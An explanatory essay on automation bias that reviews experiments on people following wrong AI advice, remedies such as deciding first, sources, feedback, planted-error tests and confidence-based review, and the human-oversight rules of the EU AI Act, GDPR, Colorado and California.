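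These experiments can show that people follow wrong advice, and that some conditions make them follow it more than others. They can't show how much harm a tool does in use, because that depends on how often it is wrong:

*wrong decisions due to bad advice = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice followed*

If half of a model's advice is wrong and people follow 73% of the wrong advice, it leads to about 37 wrong decisions in 100. If only 2% is wrong and people follow 95% of the wrong advice, it leads to about two. A more accurate model can therefore do much less harm, even if its users check its advice less.

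Users would probably check less if errors were rare. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions because trust grows with success, and a user whose tool has been right 200 times in a row has little reason to examine the next answer. People may well follow a larger share of wrong advice when it is rare than they did in the experiments. On the other hand, participants in experiments without feedback could not easily tell how bad the advice was. They may have relied on what they already thought of chatbots, in which case the high error rate would have affected their behaviour less than one might expect.

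Planted errors may also differ in kind from those a model makes itself. In Chanda and colleagues' counts, the physicians' first answers, given without CORA's help, were wrong on 27% of the questions that CORA got right and 48% of those it got wrong. CORA tended to fail on questions that the physicians also found hard, so they were least able to correct it when it was wrong. An experimenter who plants errors in randomly chosen cases will miss this pattern.

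Trials in ordinary medical work avoid these problems, because the AI makes its usual mistakes at its usual rate. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more frequent. The system marked images rather than holding a conversation, so the result may not apply to chatbots. But it shows that people who would be misled by a wrong suggestion in a laboratory can still do better work with a good tool.

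There is less evidence of this kind for language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. Software couldn't reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison covered all the notes together, so doctors could have followed a few wrong assessments without leaving a detectable pattern.

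### When following without checking is reasonable

Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI answer uncritically "cognitive surrender", but say it is "not inherently irrational". If a system is right more often than its user, following it every time will beat the user's own judgment on average.

Always following an AI model's advice can even be more accurate than weighing it against one's own judgment. In Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, in 219 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of them (78%), while the physicians were right in 141 (64%) after seeing its advice. They declined to follow it 92 times and were right to do so in only 31. Across all the questions, CORA was right 87.5% of the time and the physicians with its help 82.6%, so copying every answer would have raised the physicians' average score.

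The gap may be wider with stronger models. GPT-5, which is no longer current, got 93% of a larger set of these questions right when it could look up sources. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* concludes from results like these that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together, and physicians who supervise it could make care worse.

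The conclusion depends on the exam questions containing every fact needed to answer them, so that the physician has no facts the AI lacks. The pharmacist with the apixaban prescription may know that the assistant used an old weight, in which case she should overrule its answer, however accurate it is on average. If they have the same facts and still disagree about how to apply the dosing rule, the assistant may well be more likely to be right, but she can settle the question by checking the label.

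Following advice without checking it also requires a reason to think that the system is reliable on that type of question. The people in Capraro and colleagues' experiment couldn't have known that their model was bad at remembering film costumes. They may have been reasonable to consult it, given how often chatbots are right about other things, but that experience didn't justify 76% confidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes, tax and chest pain knows at most how the recipes turned out, which doesn't show whether its tax or medical advice is reliable.

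Professional experience may not be enough to recognize wrong advice either. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had worked with it every day, but each of them saw one patient at a time. An individual doctor can't know whether it is safe to defer to such a program until someone has collected the results from many patients.

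Whether to check a model's advice depends on the stakes as well as the odds that it is wrong, so a model that is right 98% of the time may need no check when it suggests a film but still need one when it suggests a drug dose. Always following the advice may also cause the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, and nobody has shown that it lasts.

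## Habits and arrangements that reduce over-reliance

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, radiologists saw a suggested rating with each image before they had formed their own view. An obvious remedy is to have them rate the image first. Other remedies change what appears on the screen, show people their own mistakes or keep them in practice. Most have had only modest success in trials, often because people who become warier of bad advice also become warier of good advice.

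### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others faced a *cognitive forcing function*, an obstacle meant to stop people accepting advice without thinking. They had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

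When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so the obstacles restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, the obstacles made no difference to accuracy, presumably because people who faced them did slightly worse when the AI was right.

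The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best. People also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only answers that removed the right ingredient and added the best substitute, the obstacles clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which none of three kinds of forcing reduced the influence of AI recommendations. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot customised for collaboration. Clinicians who used it diagnosed cases better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. They scored 3 points higher when the AI went first,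 but that difference could be due to chance.

Whether deciding first helps may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. With 30 minutes, people who began without a chatbot wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had one from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays.

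Time pressure also makes bad advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their work overall, but about 7% of the time an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

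A pharmacist can work out the dose and write it down before she asks the assistant. This takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so a hospital that requires it without allowing extra time may get worse decisions. The habit also doesn't suit every task. It would be impractical for a lawyer to summarise 300 pages of testimony before reading the model's summary, but she could first list what she expects to find in it.

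### How a measure can reduce over-reliance without improving judgment

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to the advice itself in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

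One group got the advice unaltered. The second group got the advice with a reminder at the end to verify the information. The third group saw the words the model had been less certain about choosing highlighted in red. The fourth group got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

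| Form of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 58% |

All three measures reduced over-reliance. *Appropriate reliance* is harder to achieve, because it means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People who follow less advice overall will accept fewer errors but also lose some of the help. Highlighting seems to have had this effect on the logic questions, although the decline in how often people followed right advice could be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer with the jars. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved towards a bad estimate fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards a good one also fell, from 91% to 67%.

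Such a trade may be worthwhile when half of the advice is wrong, but not when errors are rare. Suppose a user disagrees with a model 1,000 times and the model is right 900 times. At the rates in the table, highlighting would keep her from accepting 18 wrong answers and 126 right ones.

Only the reminder made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues suspect that users would eventually stop noticing it. Other research gives little reason to rely on such messages. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students who read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took as much of its diagnostic advice as students who saw no warning. The review distinguishes between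 doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning may make a busy person doubt an answer, but they may still use it without checking.

A product can also withhold its advice when the model is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians making treatment decisions with an inaccurate AI. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw all of the AI's advice and 62% when it withheld uncertain advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Withholding advice brought false positives back to the level of clinicians working alone. False negatives stayed higher, though only among clinicians who were new to AI, perhaps because they took the lack of advice to mean that nothing was wrong.

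### Giving people something to check

Sources have worked better than warnings. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers attribute this to the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment also suggested. A source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can also be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

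A source helps only if the reader opens it and judges it correctly. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. A user can also check for inconsistencies by asking the model the same question in two new conversations, though matching answers may both be wrong.

Questions can also direct a reader's attention. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants first answered questions about what each step assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest got no questions.

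People accepted the fewest faulty plans after the questions about assumptions and the most after the what-if questions. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. But participants considered the what-if questions more helpful. Like the low ratings in the meal experiment, this suggests that a company shouldn't choose its safeguards by asking users which ones they like.

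### Learning from one's own mistakes

Training and rewards don't prevent over-reliance on their own. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were misled despite having taken a 20-hour course, and Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the faulty answers even with rewards and feedback. But Jones and colleagues found that people became much better at discounting a consistently wrong adviser when they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

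People need this information because they can't reliably judge how well they are doing. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

A user can collect her own feedback by recording her disagreements with the assistant. A pharmacist, for example, could note both answers and which one she used, then later add which was right. If she overruled the assistant in 20 of 40 disagreements and was right in only five of those, she should probably overrule it less on that kind of question. If she followed it in the other 20 and it was wrong in 12, she also needs to check more before giving way. Cases where they agreed can't show how well she handles advice, though they may still contain errors.

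Each entry takes a minute or so, but finding out who was right can take much longer. A patient who gets too high a dose may never bleed, and if one does, perhaps nobody will trace the bleeding to the dose. So the pharmacist will learn about only some kinds of mistake unless a colleague checks a sample of her decisions against the label.

People who work together can also share what they learn about a system's failures. Blanchard and colleagues report a study in which descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task. A pharmacist can learn what to check from a ward note such as "it sometimes uses last year's weight", but not from a general warning that "AI can make mistakes". The evidence for such notes is promising but still limited.

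### Keeping a skill in use

The best-known evidence for the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Before the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. If such growths were equally common in both groups, the doctors missed about a fifth of the patients in whom they would earlier have found one.

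The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison clinics that continued without AI and didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. It also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. A doctor who has come to expect a marker on the screen might look less carefully when it is switched off, and might recover within a day of being reminded to look carefully.

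The usual suggestion is to practise regularly without the model. The pharmacist could work out every tenth dose unaided, for example, and then compare her answer with the assistant's. The Polish study didn't test this remedy, but its endoscopists were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Unaided work may therefore not be enough unless people also find out what they missed.

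If the AI is good, practicing without it on real patients deprives them of useful help. Recorded examinations and old cases avoid this problem, and they have known answers. Not every skill is worth the effort of practicing. The case for practice is strongest for people who may have to take over when a system fails, a role that Gaube and colleagues count among the purposes of human oversight.

### Testing a check with planted errors

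A hospital can plant errors in its AI assistant's output to find out whether its own pharmacists catch them, which published trials can't show. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose the hospital takes 200 of the assistant's past recommendations that a senior pharmacist has confirmed and introduces errors into 40 of them. The errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, such as a dose based on an old weight. The reviewers know that they are being tested but not which cases are tests, and the software stops any test case from reaching a patient. In this invented example, the reviewers accept 14 of the 40 wrong recommendations (35%) and reject 8 of the 160 right ones (5%).

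With so few errors, the figure of 35% is imprecise. The usual margin for a proportion is

*1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.15*

so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The hospital would need four times as many planted errors to halve that margin. It should also be careful about comparing two small tests. If it introduced a new checklist and the reviewers then accepted 8 wrong recommendations out of 40 instead of 14, the improvement could still be luck.

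The test contains far more errors than real work does, so the hospital has to convert the results. If 3% of the assistant's real recommendations are wrong, 1,000 of them contain 30 errors:

| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 970 |
| Accepted by the reviewers | About 10 | About 922 |
| Rejected by the reviewers | About 20 | About 48 |

The check would reduce the share of errors among accepted recommendations from 3% to about 1.1%. The reviewers would also reject 48 good recommendations, more than twice the number of bad ones they reject. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the cost rule for checks, including the time spent on these false alarms.

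### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

The converted figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume reviewers are as alert in ordinary work as in the test. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

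The hospital's figures suggest one reason. In the test, the reviewers rejected 34 recommendations, and 26 of those (76%) were wrong. In ordinary work they would reject about 68, of which only about 20 (29%) would be wrong. A pharmacist who keeps finding her doubts unfounded will sensibly demand stronger evidence before she rejects anything, so she will raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Boredom probably contributes too, since she now reads about 33 recommendations for each error instead of five.

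A more realistic test would spread the 40 planted errors over about 1,300 recommendations and several months. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, especially if they learn afterwards what they missed. But a hospital that stops planting them can't assume reviewers will stay as careful.

### Choosing which outputs to review

Another way to deal with rare errors is to send reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) looked at models that judge whether a text is positive or negative about someone or something. In one dataset, the model was wrong 13.2% of the time overall, but 42.2% of the time in the 10% of cases where it was least confident. Those cases contained only about a third of all the errors, so a reviewer who saw only them would not see the rest.

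How much review a system needs therefore depends on how well its confidence separates its good work from its bad. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a chosen level of confidence would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would stand. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

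*share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy of the reviewers*

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show with statistical confidence that the arrangement was at least 76% accurate, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted verdicts were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only way to meet the target was to send every case to a person.

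Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no human reviewed anything in this study. That figure may be optimistic for difficult cases, particularly if reviewers see the agent's verdict first. GPT-5.4's arrangement would still have met the target if reviewers were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if they were right 67.7% of the time. An organisation could plant errors to test whether its own reviewers are that accurate.

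### What an interface can prompt

A product or an employer can set up nearly all of these remedies, but most of them work only if the user makes an effort that nobody can observe.

| Remedy | What a product or employer can do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Hide the advice until the user enters an answer | Work out a real answer, not type anything to get past the box |
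| Reminders and highlighting | Show them with every answer | Check the answer, not just feel less sure of it |
| Sources | Link each claim to the passage behind it | Read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim |
| Feedback | Record decisions and report which were right | Change when she defers and when she doesn't |
| Practice without the model | Schedule unaided cases and score them | Do them without consulting another chatbot |
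| Planted errors | Run the test and report the results | Review ordinary cases as carefully as test cases |
| Selective review | Choose the cases and allow time for them | Judge each case on its merits |

Selective review and planted errors are the remedies that depend least on the user's goodwill. An organisation can choose which cases people review and measure how many of the planted errors they catch. If they catch too few, it can add a second reviewer or stop using the system for that task. Software can also make users wait or give their own initial answer, but a user in a hurry can wait without thinking or enter a guess.

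The patient's daughter has no employer to arrange any of this. She can write down what she thinks before she asks, open the sources, and keep a note of when the chatbot was wrong. She can't plant errors for herself, because she would know where they were. She could ask the chatbot a few questions whose answers are in her mother's medicine leaflet, but that would test the chatbot's accuracy, not her ability to notice its errors.

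## What the law requires of organisations that use AI

A hospital can decide whether to connect its scales, hire a second checker or test its reviewers, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make some measures of this kind compulsory. Most of them apply only to *high-risk* systems, and the Act divides them between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

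A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices, lifts and toys. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

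Software that recommends doses for individual patients often counts as a medical device, so the pharmacist's AI assistant is probably high-risk. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a pharmacist asks it about apixaban. But a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a dosing tool may count as the tool's provider and take on the developer's duties as well.

### What developers have to build

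Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The developer can build an oversight measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the maker of the pharmacist's assistant could display the date the patient was weighed beside each dose, and could also instruct hospitals to weigh patients again before anyone relies on a recommendation.

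The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes a version of the independent check a legal requirement, though both people start from the same match and may both trust it too much. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

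### What deployers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The hospital would have to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If the hospital had reason to think that the system could endanger patients even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to stop using the system and tell the developer or distributor, and the authorities, without undue delay.

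The table matches the main duties to the safeguards that they support.

| Duty | Who owes it | Safeguard it supports | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system's limits understandable | Developer | Choosing what to verify | Remember the limits when they matter |
| Help people stay aware of automation bias | Developer | Withholding assent | Doubt a plausible answer |
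| Let people override the output | Developer | Rejecting wrong advice | Recognise that it is wrong |
| Provide a way to stop the system | Developer | Interrupting an agent | Act before the damage happens |
| Assign competent people with authority and support | Deployer | Verification and approval | Make the check |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative | Deployer, where it controls them | Choosing inputs | Notice what the record leaves out |
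| Monitor the system and suspend it if there is a risk | Deployer | Learning from errors | Report the errors |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer | Feedback and later review | Learn from them |

The duty on input data may not cover the error in the pharmacist's case. Her patient's outdated weight is still relevant to the dose, and "representative" describes a body of data, not one person's figure. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fits better because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Neither law helps much with the tablets that the patient brought home from holiday and mentioned only to the pharmacist.

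Employers must also tell workers before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people too. This would cover a job applicant ranked by software, but not necessarily the pharmacist's patient, because a dosing assistant is more likely to be high-risk under Annex I.

### Automation bias as a legal term

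Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it places the duty on the right party. Only the developer has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, yet the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and how accountable people are for the outcome. The maker of the dosing assistant can improve the screen but can't reduce the number of prescriptions the pharmacist has to review.

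They therefore argue that the deployer has a duty too, because Article 26 requires competent overseers and someone who doesn't know about automation bias is hardly competent. This reading is plausible, but a court doesn't have to accept it.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject a literal reading of Article 14 that would let developers comply with a paragraph in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments support their view: general warnings about AI errors did little to change what people accepted. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a measure could make overseers reject too much good advice.

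A regulator would find it hard to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that someone relied too heavily on a machine, because careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials, or time stamps for signs of inattention. A hospital that had tested its reviewers with planted errors would have better evidence than training materials or time stamps.

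Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview:

*selection rate for women / selection rate for men = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%*

By the developer's standard the list is unfair, but one more woman on it would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably decide that the list was fair and leave it alone. EU discrimination law wouldn't settle the matter either, because it has relied more on context than on such ratios. If the overseer were later accused of automation bias, there would be no agreed answer to compare hers with.

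Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards were late, which has changed the timetable for the whole scheme.

### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them, mainly because companies still lacked the standards they needed to show compliance. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

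| Systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Under the exemption for existing systems, a company that starts using a program to rank job applicants in November 2027 may never have to meet the duties in Article 26 for that program, provided its design doesn't change significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers a type and model, so the developer can keep selling copies. Products built on language models change often, so many will probably lose the exemption. A developer might delay improving a product's oversight features if the changes would end its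 exemption.

For Annex I products, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. These include Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 26, on the duties of deployers. So the developer of a medical device might one day follow a different rule on oversight, while the duties of the hospital using it stayed the same.

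The regulation also weakened Article 4, on *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly. This article covers every AI system, not just high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

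The legislators reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones. Governments must now help, but the official text still says that providers and deployers "shall take measures". Cooley describes the change as a shift towards support from the Commission and member states, which could give the wrong impression that the duty has passed to governments.

A short course would presumably be enough in many workplaces. It might not achieve much, since even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial followed wrong advice. But Article 4 is the only one of these three articles that already applies to the hospital, and the only one that will apply when staff use an ordinary chatbot for work that isn't high-risk.

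### Private users owe nothing

The patient's daughter is a private user, so she isn't a deployer. Article 2(10) (in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also exempts individuals from the deployer's obligations when their use is purely personal and non-professional. She doesn't have to check an answer, keep a record or learn about automation bias, and no organisation has to train her or give her a second reader.

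The rules on human oversight apply only to AI used at work, and it would be hard to extend them to private use. An authority could enforce a duty to check answers only by inspecting private conversations, and a fine would make little sense when the person at risk is, say, the user's own mother. Private users still benefit from the developer's duties, such as the rule that a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine.

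Personal tools used at work are harder to classify. If the pharmacist uses the chatbot on her own phone to ask about a patient, her use is professional, so the exemption for personal use doesn't apply. Whether she or the hospital is the deployer may depend on whether the hospital allowed this use.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

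The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

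The Court applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person seriously. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a score. The second condition was clearly met because SCHUFA's computers calculated the score without human help. On the third, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision, even though a bank acts on it afterwards.

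The Court also reasoned that OQ would otherwise have a right to an explanation of the score but be unable to get one from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling made credit scores unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

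This test is easier to apply than the one in Article 14, because a court can compare the scores with the outcomes and doesn't have to establish what the bank's employees were thinking. However, the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out. The judgment gives no percentage at which a score becomes a decision. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If 97 of 100 low scores lead to refusal, the loan officers may be following the scores blindly, or they may have examined each file and found that the score was right. The Court didn't have to distinguish these cases, and the difference may not matter much to an applicant who wants an explanation.

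The case also did not involve a tool that an organisation uses internally. If a hospital both runs the dosing assistant and decides on the dose, there is no split between two companies that could leave the patient without an explanation. A court might extend the reasoning to a pharmacist who approves everything the assistant suggests, but that would be a further step.

The July 2026 regulation on AI didn't amend the GDPR, but the Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate package on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states left that change out.

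### Colorado and California

In the United States, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

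Under the new law, deployers no longer need a risk management programme or a yearly impact assessment, and health care organisations, insurers and creditors get special arrangements (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). Most of the remaining duties concern the person affected. A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, provide information within 30 days of an adverse outcome and keep records for three years. In certain circumstances it must also correct wrong data and offer "meaningful human review" (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

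California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. The state's privacy agency completed its rules in September 2025, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

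If an employer uses software to rank job applicants and a recruiter approves each rejection, the legal effect of the recruiter's involvement varies considerably depending on which law applies.

| Law | Effect of the recruiter's involvement | What makes it count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The employer has to provide it | Competence, training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | It can take the decision outside the prohibition | Article 22 has no definition, but it may not count if the score decides nearly every case |
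| Colorado | A rejected applicant may have a right to it afterwards | The review must be "meaningful" |
| California | It can take the software outside the rules | Understanding, analysis and authority |

In California, and to some extent under the GDPR, an employer has a reason to involve a person in a decision, because it then avoids other duties. This is a fair exchange if the recruiter actually analyses each application. If she only appears to, applicants lose both her judgment and the notice they would otherwise have received. California's definition guards against this better than the GDPR's word "solely", although European data protection authorities took a similar position in their 2018 guidelines, which say that a token gesture isn't enough. But the employer still makes the first decision about whether her involvement qualifies.

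Colorado's wording leaves less room for this. A ranking can materially influence a recruiter's decision, so her signature alone doesn't seem to exempt the software from the law. But review after a rejection protects only people who find out about it and ask. Later review can also come too late, since the pharmacist's patient could have a bleed before anyone reviewed her dose.

The EU AI Act also has an exemption. A developer can conclude that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Cooley notes that the developer must still register the system and can't use the exemption for software that profiles people. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that a tool meant only to prepare a human decision may in practice determine it.

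### Two objections to oversight rules

All these laws rest on the assumption that a suitable person with suitable powers will improve the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and challenged that assumption. Green argued that people can't do what such policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell the difference. Green therefore also objected that requiring an overseer who can't correct a flawed system makes the system look acceptable without making it safe. A government agency can buy a program it should have rejected, and answer critics by pointing to the official who signs off on its output.

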